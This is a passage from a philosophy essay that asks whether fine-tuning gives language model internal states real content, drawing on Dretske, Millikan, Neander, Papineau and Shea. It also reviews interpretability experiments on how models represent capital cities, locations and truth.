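One reply is that a state only has to be reliable under certain background conditions. A doorbell indicates a visitor only if a faulty wire doesn't also ring it. Similarly, if K's mistakes all concern countries that people seldom write about, K may be perfectly reliable for the rest. But any state is perfectly reliable under conditions chosen to leave out its mistakes, so we would need to describe the conditions without mentioning whether K is right. "Countries with plenty of text about them" meets this requirement, but whether K makes no mistakes about those countries is an empirical question.

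The other reply is to relax the standard for indication. Lockery and Stich describe indication as strong correlation. *The explanatory role of information* (Dennett, Dretske and colleagues, 1994) uses mutual information, a statistical measure that comes in degrees. In the example, our uncertainty about whether a city is a capital is about 0.70 bits, and knowing whether K is active removes about 0.53 bits. That is plenty for learning to use, and a theory of recruitment should presumably count whatever learning can use.

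Under the relaxed standard, however, K carries some information about many things, including what people write and what raters believe. The strict standard excluded some of these candidates, but now recruitment alone has to determine which of them K represents. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, although he thinks its failure points towards a better theory. A defender of the argument from fine-tuning doesn't have to rescue Dretske's exact definition, and the relaxed version seems better to rely on.

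### Rewards that meet no need

In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) denied that computers deal with information in the true sense, because symbols would need to "have a relevance for the entity manipulating them". A reward for answering "Canberra" doesn't matter to a language model, whereas food matters to a hungry rat.

As Ludwig explains Dretske's account in *Explaining Behavior*, a pure desire for something is a tendency to build links between indicators and movements when the movements produce that thing. The thing doesn't have to be good for the animal. Rats, for example, will press a lever for saccharin, which has no food value. A network in training also builds links when its answers bring rewards, so it seems to have the same general kind of tendency.

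However, this tendency belongs to the network and the training program together, and the program is no longer running when people use the finished model, so by Dretske's definition the finished model has no such desire. Its states can keep the functions they acquired in training, just as a rat that lost the ability to learn would still know what the light meant. But Dretske thought of beliefs as maps by which an animal steers, and it is unclear what a model without desires is steering towards.

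So the objection has some force against saying that models have beliefs, but less against saying that their states have content. For a state to get its function, Dretske requires only that learning gave it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. If relevance means more than that, such as having something to lose, he would need to add it as a condition.

### Who chooses the indicator

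The rat is Dretske's model case of a function that nobody assigned, even though an experimenter decides what earns the rat its food. So the fact that developers decide what to reward doesn't by itself show that they assigned K its function, as a thermostat's designer assigns one to the strip.

The rat and the thermostat differ in how the indicator is selected. The engineer connects the strip to the furnace because she knows that it bends with temperature, whereas the experimenter doesn't connect anything inside the rat. Which of the rat's states comes to control the lever depends on which ones occurred when the light was on, and the experimenter may not know which they are. Developers are like the experimenter in that they choose the rewards, but training selects K, and they may never learn that K exists. If someone searched the model's activations, found K and connected it to "yes" by hand,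 K would be like the strip.

The rat already liked food before it entered the cage, whereas developers supply both the model's goal and its learning rule. But supplying these doesn't mean that the developers connected K to the answer. Dretske also didn't seem to think that manufactured things are limited to borrowed content. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (2009), he says he believes the title, as long as its words are taken in the relevant sense, which he admits he can't specify. Someone who believes this about minds can hardly deny that something has one just because people made it.

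The reply does restrict the case for K to what happened during training. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models have undergone selection at least as much as other artefacts have, because people choose among designs. But for Dretske, functions that come from such choices would be assigned, so a defender can't appeal to them.

### Recruited for the fact or for the raters' approval

Suppose a technician watches the light through a window and releases food if the rat presses the lever while she believes the light is on. The reward now depends on her belief, but the rat's state still depends on the light. If she is occasionally wrong, the state will still match the light, not her mistaken belief. It seems right to say that learning recruited the state because it indicates the light, and that the technician was part of the feeding apparatus.

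Raters who know their capitals are like the technician. If K depended on capitals as directly as the rat's state depends on the light, this comparison would favour the fact over the raters' approval as K's content. But K depends on what people wrote, and raters' beliefs also come largely from what people say and write. K is more like the state of a rat that sits in the dark and learns about the light by overhearing people talk about it. That state might indicate the light, or only what people thought about the light.

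The answer depends on which indicators the model has from pretraining. Suppose it has K, which is active for real capitals, and another state, W, which is active for cities that people commonly take to be capitals. The two states match for most cities but differ for some, such as Sydney. Training will favour K if the raters check the facts about those cities, and W if they share the common mistake. In the first case training recruits a state because it indicates capitals, and in the second because it indicates what people believe.

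A model might also have W but nothing like K. Well-informed raters could then reduce W's influence on questions where it misleads, but they could not recruit a better indicator, because the model would have none. Fine-tuning might improve W itself, though experiments would have to show whether it does.

Dretske's theory also explains why the model's states don't represent raters' stray clicks. No state indicated those clicks, so training can't have recruited a state because it indicated them.

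Consistent mistakes are harder for Dretske's theory to explain. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) argues that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's can't easily allow for states that are wrong in the same way every time. Her example is colour experience, which would be wrong in this way if nothing were really coloured. Suppose all the training text and raters gave Sydney as Australia's capital, and a state that occurs only with this question led the model to give the same answer. Sydney isn't the capital, so the state never indicated that it is. Training therefore can't have recruited the state for indicating that, and Dretske can't say that the state is wrong about Australia.

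A general state K can be wrong in this case. If K matched the facts about nearly every other country, and training recruited it because it did, then K has the function of indicating capitals and is in error when it is active for Sydney. This conclusion requires either the relaxed standard of reliability or background conditions that exclude Australia for some reason other than K's error.

### A different demand from Millikan's

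On Millikan's theory, a state can represent something it seldom coincides with, if its users succeeded because of the times when it did. Papineau's example is the vervets' unreliable eagle alarm. On Dretske's strict standard, the alarm doesn't indicate eagles, so learning could not recruit it for indicating them. Even on a relaxed standard, the correlation must be good enough to explain why learning gave the state control over behaviour.

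The two theories also give pretraining different roles. On Dretske's theory, but not Millikan's, K is about capitals partly because of the information it carries from the training text, and rewarding true answers can't replace that information.

Dretske's theory therefore suits the argument from fine-tuning as Coelho Mollo and Millière state it. But unlike Millikan's, it requires that before raters judged any answers, the model already had a state that tracked which cities are capitals, or one that training could turn into such a state. If the model's states tracked only what people say about capitals, fine-tuning could recruit them only to indicate what people say.

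## Fact, belief or text: which of them an internal state represents

A state that tracks which city people call the capital will nearly always also track which city is the capital. If the state helped a model during training by matching one, it almost always matched the other too. Philosophers call this functional indeterminacy, meaning that one history of selection fits several descriptions of a state's function, and so several contents.

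### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that teleosemantics faces this problem. Suppose, unrealistically, that in the frog's ancestral surroundings all flies were small, dark and moving, and nothing else was. Snapping at flies was then just as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, and we can describe the frog's visual system as a detector of either. But the descriptions differ on what counts as a mistake. When a pellet goes past, a state that means "fly" or "food" is wrong, while one that means "small dark moving thing" is right. When an edible beetle goes past, "food" is right and "fly" is wrong.

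The problem remains even if one of these properties sometimes occurs without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen. This let them graze on higher ground, so they ate better and more of them survived. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's visual system persisted because it responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them and feed itself. The explanation includes both the look of the prey and its food value.

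In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson raises a separate problem: why a toad's state is about the worm in front of it and not the worm-shaped image on its retina. Both cause the state, and the toad's visual system evolved to respond to worms by responding to such images. People who argue about whether the state means "worm" or "edible snack" agree that it is about the thing on the ground and disagree only about which property it attributes to that thing.

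Both problems arise for language models. A state about Canberra might represent it as Australia's capital or as the seat of its government. Canberra is both, but in the Netherlands the capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague. The problem of distance is whether the state is about Canberra at all, or only about something nearer to the model, such as what people write.

### Five candidates

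Suppose someone asks a fine-tuned model for the capital of Australia, and an internal state leads it to answer "Canberra". The state could represent any of at least five things.

| What the state might represent | When it would be wrong |
|---|---|
| The prompt contains certain tokens, such as "capital" and "Australia" | The prompt contains "Austria" instead |
| "Canberra" is the city name that most often occurs with those tokens | "Sydney" occurs with them more often |
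| Texts say that Canberra is the capital | Most texts say it is another city |
| Raters believe that Canberra is the capital | Raters believe it is Sydney |
| Canberra is the capital | Another city is the capital |

How often words occur together doesn't always match what a writer is claiming. On a page about common mistakes, "Sydney" might appear next to "capital" twenty times because the writer is explaining that Sydney is not the capital of Australia.

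In the frog, a single causal chain runs from the fly, through the light it reflects and the image on the retina, to the internal state a moment later. The model's state has causes that reach it by two routes. The tokens in the prompt produce the state when the model runs, but the fact, the writers' beliefs and the texts had their effect earlier, during training, and the raters' beliefs had theirs during fine-tuning. So it is less clear which of the model's causes count as near and which as far, and philosophers worked out most of the solutions with perception in mind.

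### What the system can respond to

Karen Neander's solution is to identify a state's content from the causes that selection tuned the system to respond to. A frog's visual system cannot detect food value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that a system does not have. So the frog's state means something like "small dark moving thing". A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls her the most prominent proponent of "producer teleosemantics", which starts from the mechanism that makes a representation.

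Neander adds a condition to determine whether a state represents a distant cause or a nearer one. Selection favoured the frog's response to light because responding to light was a means of responding to prey, and the reverse was not true. The state is therefore about the prey.

A trained language model responds to its prompt, but if Australia moved its capital tomorrow, the internal state that produces the answer "Canberra" would occur just as before. On a strict reading of Neander's approach, that state can therefore represent only the prompt, or perhaps the question the prompt expresses. This reading rules out the fact, the beliefs and the texts, because the trained model does not respond to them.

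The strict reading may be unfair, since Neander offered the theory for sensory states, and a state that depends on years of accumulated text is more like a memory. If we count training as part of the system, the system does respond to texts, and through them to what writers believed and to the facts. In Garson's restatement of Neander's condition, if a nearer cause carries information about a farther one and not the reverse, the farther one is the content. Texts about Australia carry information about its capital, so this version rules out tokens, co-occurrence and what texts say as the content, and presumably writers' beliefs too.

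But a rule of always choosing the farther cause can select one that is too remote. Garson describes Peter Schulte's thought experiment in which insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium snap only at the red ones. Redness carries information about potassium, so under this rule the toad's state represents "potassium-rich snack", although Neander wanted such states to represent only visible features. Similarly, Canberra is the capital because Australian politicians compromised on a site between Sydney and Melbourne. Their decision led to the fact, just as the fact led to the texts, but it would be odd to say that the model's state is about the decision.

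Neander's own wording, in terms of means, avoids this result, but it is unclear how it applies to raters. Training might have favoured tracking the facts as a means of agreeing with raters, or the reverse.

Papineau thinks Neander wrongly assumes that unhelpful surroundings alone cannot make a healthy animal misrepresent something. On Neander's view, a healthy frog that snaps at a speck of mud has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, a model in good working order whose training texts all named Sydney as Australia's capital would make no mistake about Australia when it answered "Sydney". Calling that answer an error requires a theory that does not limit content to what the system can detect.

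### Many routes to one thing

Dretske discussed the problem of distance using the example of marine bacteria. Tiny magnets inside them guide them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free mud they need. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. We would like to say that the magnets misrepresented where the safe mud was. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and that they did so correctly.

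In 1986 Dretske argued that an organism needs more than one way of detecting a thing in order to represent it. Garson illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that can either see or hear a rattlesnake. Suppose the image on the rat's retina and the sound of the rattle can each cause the same internal state. On Dretske's argument, the state represents the snake, which is common to both, rather than the image or the sound, because either one can cause the state without the other.

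Someone could still say that the state means "snake-shaped image or rattling sound". Dretske therefore required that the animal be able to learn new signs of the same thing, such as the snake's smell, so that no fixed list of signs gives the content. Garson adds that the rat has no mechanism with the function of responding to a particular list. It has one that responds to whatever signs it has learned. (Philosophers still disagree about whether this solves the problem.)

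A language model could reach the same internal state by many routes, through different wordings and languages. "What is the capital of Australia?", "Name the Australian capital" and "Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ?" have few tokens in common, so if they all produce the same state, it is not about the tokens in any one of them. It is not about a fixed list of wordings either, because users can always think of another, such as "Let's call a capital city a blick. What is the blick of Australia?" If a model has one state for all these prompts, that is a good reason to think the state does not represent tokens or patterns of co-occurrence in any single language.

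It also matters where the routes meet. The sight, sound and smell of a snake meet at the snake itself, whereas the many wordings of a question show only that the state tracks what the user is asking. To connect the state with Canberra, we need the routes by which training made it lead to the word "Canberra". There are many of these too, including English encyclopaedias, French news reports and Indonesian schoolbooks. But the French journalist and the schoolbook writer both wrote "Canberra" because they believed it was the capital, so these routes meet at people's beliefs before they reach the fact. A rat that knew of snakes only from other rats' alarm calls would be in the same position, however many kinds of call there were.

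A defender could reply that "what people believe" is not a single thing. Millions of people have their own beliefs about Australia, new writers keep adding more, and the fact is the only cause they all share. This reply would be strong if each writer had found out the capital independently. But most of them learned it from someone else, and their beliefs may trace back to the same few reference books. If they share a misconception, its cause is something other than the fact, such as Sydney's fame.

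Adding routes also does little to separate belief from fact, because independent routes make the two agree more often. Suppose a model learns from texts in five languages, and the writers in each language are wrong about the capitals of 10% of countries. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three of the five are wrong about a given country is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

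which comes to fewer than two countries out of 190. The majority view and the fact then coincide almost everywhere, so hardly any cases could tell us which of them the state tracks. If the writers in all five languages copy from one source, they are wrong about the same 19 countries. Those cases do separate belief from fact, but there the texts will have led the state to match the belief.

Some texts depend on the fact but not on that belief. Someone who compiles a list of embassy addresses has to know where the embassies are, but needs no opinion about which city is the capital. If such lists helped to shape the state, Dretske's argument would begin to support the view that the state represents the fact. How much models rely on such lists is an empirical question.

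Schulte's solution would favour belief. It relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception stable while the sensory input varies, so that a sheet of paper looks white both in daylight and in a dim room. To exclude long lists of inputs as the content, Schulte says that a state represents its least disjunctive cause, or the more immediate one if two causes are equally disjunctive. "People believe that Canberra is the capital" is no more disjunctive than "Canberra is the capital", and the belief is the more immediate cause. But Schulte meant the rule for perception, and Garson considers the requirement about disjunctions ad hoc.

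### The condition for success

Papineau starts from what a state leads to, not from what causes it. Some consumer responds to the state with a piece of behaviour that has a certain end, and the state represents the condition that ensures the behaviour will achieve that end. A frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt, so its state means "flying insect". (On Millikan's similar theory, it means "food".)

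However, an insect does the frog no good unless the frog swallows and digests it, so the state could instead mean "stomach filler", "nutrient source" or even "reproduction enhancer". Papineau once thought that nothing decided between such readings. He changed his mind because each part of an animal has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. If a frog catches an insect but cannot digest it, the fault lies with the stomach and not with the system that aimed the tongue, whose specific function was to catch the insect.

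The layers that turn a model's state into an answer produce a true answer, the rater prefers it, a program records her choice, and an update strengthens the layers' connections. If the rater accidentally clicks the wrong answer, the layers have not malfunctioned. Papineau's method therefore rules out contents about clicks and rewards. It also rules out the tokens in the prompt as the content, because their presence does not ensure that any particular answer will succeed. If raters preferred true answers that went against the usual wording, the method also rules out co-occurrence and what most texts say.

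The method does not separate the fact from the raters' belief. Catching, swallowing and digesting happen one after another, so we can ask which is the most immediate. But when a model writes "Canberra", it gives both a true answer and an answer the rater believes, and neither is a later effect of the other.

A case imagined by Paul Pietroski suggests what might separate them. Creatures called kimu evolve a state that red things cause. It makes them climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Papineau's theory, the state means something like "snorf-free", because approaching red things brings the kimu no other benefit. Pietroski finds this implausible, since the kimu may never have seen a snorf. Papineau replies that if the state guided many kinds of behaviour, such as finding apples and climbing hills, its content would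 have to be a condition that served all those ends, which might well be "red".

A language model's state may also serve many purposes. If raters judge every answer, their beliefs could explain all of the state's successes. But training might also reward the model for tasks in which nobody's belief about capitals affects the outcome, such as directing a traveller to an embassy that turns out to be there. The raters' beliefs would not explain those successes, while the fact about which city is the capital could help to explain all of them.

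### The most direct explanation of success

Psychologists have similar disputes about content. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) mentions the question of whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behaviour. He proposes finding the correlation that explains a system's success without relying on a further correlation.

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, quotes Shea applying this to the frog. The state's correlation with little black things helps explain how frogs fed themselves only if we add that little black things were often nutritious. Its correlation with nutritious flying objects helps explain this without that addition, so the state represents a nutritious flying object.

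What directly explains a language model's success depends on its task. If the task is to give true answers, a match between the internal state and the fact explains success directly. A match with what texts say or what raters believe explains it only if we also assume that those texts or beliefs are usually true. If the task is to give answers that raters prefer, a match with their beliefs explains success directly, and a match with the fact explains it only if we also assume that raters usually know the facts. If the task is only to predict the next word, the direct explanation is a match with how words co-occur.

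Shea's test can therefore reduce the list to one candidate, but only once we know the task. An outcome counts as a system's task if the system produces it across a range of inputs and conditions, and if a process such as learning has stabilised it or someone has designed the system to produce it. In a fine-tuned model, true answers and preferred answers may both meet these requirements, because they are the same on most questions.

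Egan objects that Shea's test depends on what theorists find convenient. The frog's state correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious objects, and the frog exploits all three correlations. We prefer the explanation in terms of nutritious objects because it is the simplest one once we describe the task as getting nutrients. Egan concludes that content is a useful gloss on explanations that would work without it. Shea answers that explanations rest on objective relations of dependence, which other sciences also take for granted.

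He may be right about the frog, since few people would deny that getting food was what mattered. But people disagree about whether a language model's task is to tell the truth or to satisfy raters, so Egan's objection has more force against applying the test to language models.

### What makes the candidates agree

Some philosophers combine the rival readings or look for a connection between them. Nicholas Agar suggests that the frog's state means "small, dark, moving frog food". Similarly, the model's state would mean that Canberra is the capital and that people believe it is. But then the state would be wrong if the model named the real capital while everyone else was mistaken, which is hard to accept.

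Manolo Martínez proposes that the frog's state represents whatever kind of thing explains why these properties occur together. Small dark moving things around the frog are often nutritious because they are flies, so the state means "fly". This idea looks promising for language models. Texts name Canberra as Australia's capital, and writers and raters believe it is, largely because it is the capital. A model's internal state therefore more plausibly represents that fact than the fact's effects on texts and people.

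Unlike flies, capitals are not a natural kind, but Marc Artiga has extended the proposal to other sorts of content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing solutions to the indeterminacy problem fail, and he develops a version of teleosemantics based on explanation.

The proposal works less well when everyone shares a mistake. If texts and raters all named Sydney as Australia's capital, they might agree because Sydney is large and famous. There would then be no good reason to say that a state that responded only to questions about Australia was about its capital. The case for a general state for capitals would be better, because for most countries the fact of which city is the capital would still explain the agreement.

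### Living with what remains

Coelho Mollo and Millière spend little time on the problem. In a footnote, they say that philosophers' metaphysical worries about determinate content are "misguided" if theories of content are scientific and explanatory. This seems reasonable for the frog, because a biologist can explain how frogs feed without deciding between "fly" and "small dark moving thing".

It is less convincing as a response to the whole list of candidates. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some states are about the world and not only about text, so they must at least rule out the candidates that concern only text. The choice between fact and belief also matters for explanation. In their 2026 summary, they say that a good theory of content for neural networks should explain how error is possible. If all the raters think the capital is Sydney, we must choose between fact and belief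 before we can say whether the answer "Sydney" is an error.

Mann and Pain answer a related complaint, that selection cannot determine the description under which a state represents something. They argue that teleosemantics does not have to determine this, provided it explains how states can be true or false. "Canberra" and "the city where Australia's parliament meets" pick out the same place, so perhaps a theory need not determine which description fits the model's state. But this reply does not extend to the choice between fact and belief, because a theory that leaves that choice open does not explain when the state is true. Canberra could be the capital without anyone believing it, and everyone could believe it was the capital when it wasn't.

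Another response is to accept that the content is indeterminate. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that this may be how things are and not just a failure of the theory. A representation can have several candidate contents if it meets a theory's conditions for each of them, but those conditions still rule out other contents. Bergman imagines a crude theory on which a thought is about whatever helped to cause it. The thought that one's mother is tall could then be about her height or about the Christmas visit that brought it to mind, but not about Neil Armstrong's being the first man on the moon.

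Suppose the model's state could represent either the real capital or the city that raters believe is the capital, and that the raters are right about 180 countries and share a mistake about ten. For the 180 countries, both readings agree on whether the state is correct. If Australia is one of them and the state picks out Melbourne, the state is wrong on both. For the other ten, a state that picks out the real capital is correct on one reading and wrong on the other, and no fact settles which verdict is right.

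The argument from fine-tuning can hold even if it is unsettled whether the state is about Australia or about what raters believe, since both are outside text. If word co-occurrence were still a candidate, even the claim that the state is about more than text would be unsettled. So it is worth ruling out as many candidates as possible, even if more than one remains.

Bergman holds indeterminate theories to the same standards as any other theory of content. They should allow for error and explain both the behaviour a representation produces and how it carries information. They should also fit the contents we ordinarily attribute, and may do this better than other theories when people disagree about what those contents are. Bergman earlier compared the frog's case to the vagueness of words like "tall" and "heap", but now thinks the two are probably different phenomena.

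### Contents with no human name

People can easily describe all five candidates. But if a model does not categorise things as people do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their summary, its internal states may have contents that are partly or fully "alien" and match no human concept.

For example, a state might be active for most capitals and also for New York and Geneva, where many international organisations have offices, but not for the capitals of very small countries. It might track something like how much diplomatic news comes from a city. Its content could still be about the world, because it would depend on what diplomats do and not only on how people write. The state would lead the model to the correct answer, "Canberra", but it would not represent Canberra as the capital.

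Users could then misunderstand the model even when they agreed with every word it wrote. If an output gets its meaning from the internal states behind it, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" might not mean quite what we take it to mean. (Someone who thinks that a model's words get their meaning from public language would disagree.)

The suggestion also makes it easy to explain away mistakes. If the state is active for New York, we could say that it wrongly represents New York as a capital, or that it correctly represents New York as a centre of diplomacy. If we always chose a content that made the state correct, it could never be wrong, and the disjunction problem would return. So a teleosemanticist needs evidence from training before calling the content alien. If the state's activity for New York helped the model predict text or give better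 answers, that supports a content that includes New York. If it only led to errors that training had not yet corrected, it is better to say that the state represents capitals and is sometimes wrong.

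## What experiments inside language models show about function

Before we can determine whether training kept a state because it tracked capitals or because it tracked something like diplomatic news, we have to find the state. So far we have only assumed that K exists. Researchers can look for states like K because they can read and change every activation in a language model, which they can't do in a brain. They mainly use probes, which show what information a state carries, and interventions, which show whether the model uses that information, but neither method shows what training selected the state for.

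### Carrying information

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) surveys the first method. To look for K, researchers would record the activations for several hundred city names and train a probe (a separate classifier) to pick out the capitals. They would then test it on cities left out of its training, since a probe can also succeed on its training cities by memorising them.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses probes to turn a philosophical account of representation into something researchers can test. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

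1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding takes these from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and offers them as building blocks for a theory rather than a full definition.

A successful probe is enough for the information criterion. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

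I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z before we look at the activations, and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so H(Z) minus the loss is a minimum for the information. In the earlier example, where 190 of 1,000 cities were capitals, H(Z) was about 0.70 bits. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.5 bits about which cities are capitals.

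That is weak evidence, because probes might also detect embassies, population or the number of letters in the name from the same activations. As with the first probe of Othello-GPT, the classifier may also be computing something that the model itself never computes.

### Using information

Harding would test whether a model uses information about a property by removing that information from the activations, leaving everything else as it was, and checking whether the model does worse at its task.

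Removing the information and leaving other information intact are both hard. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so Harding uses probes as a substitute for those layers. An edit counts as removing the information only if it makes every successful probe of a plausible kind less certain. The activations also carry information about many properties at once. If an edit meant to erase "is a capital" also erased which country the city is in, the model would do badly on questions about capitals, but its errors would not be evidence about K.

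Calling something "worse" also requires a standard. Harding stipulates the task, for instance judging whether sentences are grammatical. This suits her purpose, which is to explain what models do, but it leaves open where the standard comes from, the question that matters most for teleosemantics.

### Getting it wrong

Harding gives the example of BERT, an early language model, classifying the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could test this by correcting the model's internal state so that it marks the word as a noun, then checking whether the classification improves.

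*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts something close to Harding's first two criteria but rejects the third. It argues that a test for whether something is a representation doesn't need to mention error, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still bring reliable success at a particular task. The vervets' eagle alarm fits this argument, since it is usually wrong but still serves its function.

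The argument from fine-tuning must account for error, however, because fine-tuning is supposed to provide a standard of error. Suppose K is active for Sydney, and a researcher switches it off so that the model stops saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The edit improves the model if success means giving true answers, but makes it worse if success means pleasing raters who think the capital is Sydney. The researcher sees the same change in the model under either standard.

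### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

In Coelho Mollo and Millière's case of Lucky Pre-Training, the lucky model and its fine-tuned twin have the same parameters, but some states are supposed to have content in only one of them. Every probe and intervention will give the same results in both models. Anyone who agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière must therefore accept that experiments on a finished model can't establish content by themselves.

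Biologists are in much the same position. Stopping a frog's heart shows what the heart does now, but not what selection kept it for. Biologists can usually infer the second from the first, because complicated organs rarely do something useful by accident. We can make the same inference about K. If a state carries information about capitals, the later layers depend on it, and that dependence produces the answers that training rewarded, then selection is a good explanation of the dependence.

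To check the history more directly, researchers can also save copies of a model at many points in training, repeat the measurements on each copy, and see when the later layers began to rely on the state and which rewards came just before.

### From a country to its capital

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied how models recall capital cities. They showed a model one example, France and Paris, and asked it for the capital of Poland. Each layer of the model adds vectors to a running total, and the final total determines the next word. The researchers could therefore check which word the total after any given layer would produce.

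In GPT2-Medium, a small model from 2019, the leading word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" by the end of layer 19. One component of layer 19 had added a vector that changed the leading word from the country to its capital.

Merullo and colleagues then inserted this vector while the model processed nonsense, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. Nothing in the text indicated that a capital should come next, but the vector made "Beijing" the model's top prediction. The full dataset covered 248 countries and territories. On average, the vector moved the capital from about tenth place to third in the model's ranking of next words, and it put the capital first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases it had no real effect. The researchers suspect that the model had learned only weak associations for countries that people seldom write about. Sometimes the vector produced the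 wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

A vector that works for many countries is closer to a general rule than to a list of memorised pairs, and the case for selection requires something general. GPT-2 had no preference fine-tuning, so training on prediction alone can produce a mechanism that maps countries to their capitals.

The vector might instead lead to a country's best-known city, which is usually its capital. The second dataset helps here because it covers American states, whose capitals, such as Sacramento and Albany, are often not their best-known cities. For the states, the vector moved the capital from about 17th place to fourth, which suggests that it does more than pick out famous cities. Confirming this would require showing that Sacramento rose further than Los Angeles. Even that would not show whether the vector reflects the facts or what people write about them, since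 people write that Sacramento is the capital.

### Moving a city on the model's map

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) found that simple probes could recover the locations of places from the activations of Llama-2 models. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models use such information about latitude and longitude. The researchers used probes to guide edits to the activations for cities in 100 countries, changing the activations in small steps instead of adding a fixed vector.

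In the main test, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence saying which country a city is in. Chen and colleagues took the activation for the city's name at layer 12 and changed it in 80 steps, either towards the city's true coordinates or away from them. Moving it towards them raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The researchers suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates could help only a little.

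The collapse may have nothing to do with location. Eighty steps in the wrong direction may leave an activation so unlike anything the model normally produces that the later layers fail for other reasons. This is why Harding wants an edit to leave everything else unchanged. In an earlier test, which used a separate classifier to predict the country, the researchers also tried random changes, which made no difference. They describe no such comparison for the sentences.

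A smaller result seems to be stronger evidence that the activation encodes location. Moving the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea. The scores changed in the direction we would expect if the activation encoded location, though not by enough to alter the classifier's answer. General damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but it could also occur if the activation encoded which place names people tend to mention together.

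### Matching the facts or matching the words

Williams proposes a test to compare these two explanations. Researchers would alter a model's activations in one way to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and in another to match the pairs of names that most often occur together. The change that helped the model more would show which match the model relies on.

Williams would judge success by the standard set during training, which is probable text for a pretrained model and true or otherwise appropriate answers for a fine-tuned one.

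To test whether an internal state tracks the facts or word statistics, researchers can edit it to match each and compare how well the model performs. This is the right comparison, but in fine-tuned models the choice of performance measure can decide the result. Suppose a model is asked for the capitals of 190 countries, its later layers name whichever city the state picks out, and in 40 of the countries the most-mentioned city is not the capital. Editing the state to match the facts gives 190 true answers, and editing it to match the word statistics gives 150. Matching the facts would score 40 higher whatever the state had tracked before the edit. If the measure were instead approval from raters who always preferred the most-mentioned city, matching the word statistics would score 40 higher.

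So researchers should also record what the state picked out for those 40 countries before they changed it. If the state already picked out mostly capitals and the later layers relied on it, that would be evidence about the model and not just about the measure.

The danger is smaller for a pretrained model, because it is judged by how well it predicts text. If matching the facts helped such a model more than matching the word statistics, the choice of standard would not have guaranteed that result. What people say about capitals could still explain the result, since most people say that Canberra is the capital of Australia even if they mention Sydney more often.

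### Before and after fine-tuning

The argument from fine-tuning is about a change, so the most direct evidence comes from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions that had only instruction tuning and with Instruct versions, which had gone through every stage of post-training.

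The researchers first examined where the models store facts. They asked a model whether a statement was true, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or the same sentence with Seattle in place of Paris. They then reran the false statement with a single activation copied in from the true one. If this made the model more likely to answer "true", the activation carried some of the relevant knowledge. They repeated this for every layer and word to map where the knowledge was. For 238 pairs of statements about cities, the maps for the pretrained Llama and for Instruct had a correlation of 0.99, and for the other kinds of statement the correlation was at least 0.98.

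Du and colleagues also copied activations between the pretrained model and the further-trained one. Activations from the pretrained model nearly always worked in the further-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that later training keeps the old representations of facts usable and develops some new ones.

They next looked for a direction linked to truth by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. This direction was very similar in all the versions of Llama. The pretrained model's direction classified Instruct's activations for statements about cities as true or false with 96% accuracy, compared with 95% for Instruct's own direction. It also worked as well as Instruct's own direction for changing Instruct's answers.

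Training may have strengthened this direction. When applied to the pretrained model's own activations, the same direction correctly classified only 81% of city statements. So after training, true and false statements about cities were easier to tell apart along a direction that already existed. This may be specific to cities, because the changes for the other five kinds of statement were small, with three increases and two decreases.

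Adding Instruct's own direction for refusing harmful requests to its activations made it refuse every request in a harmless set, but adding the pretrained model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Later training can therefore change a direction considerably. It seems not to have changed the truth direction that much, perhaps because the pretrained model already had a usable one.

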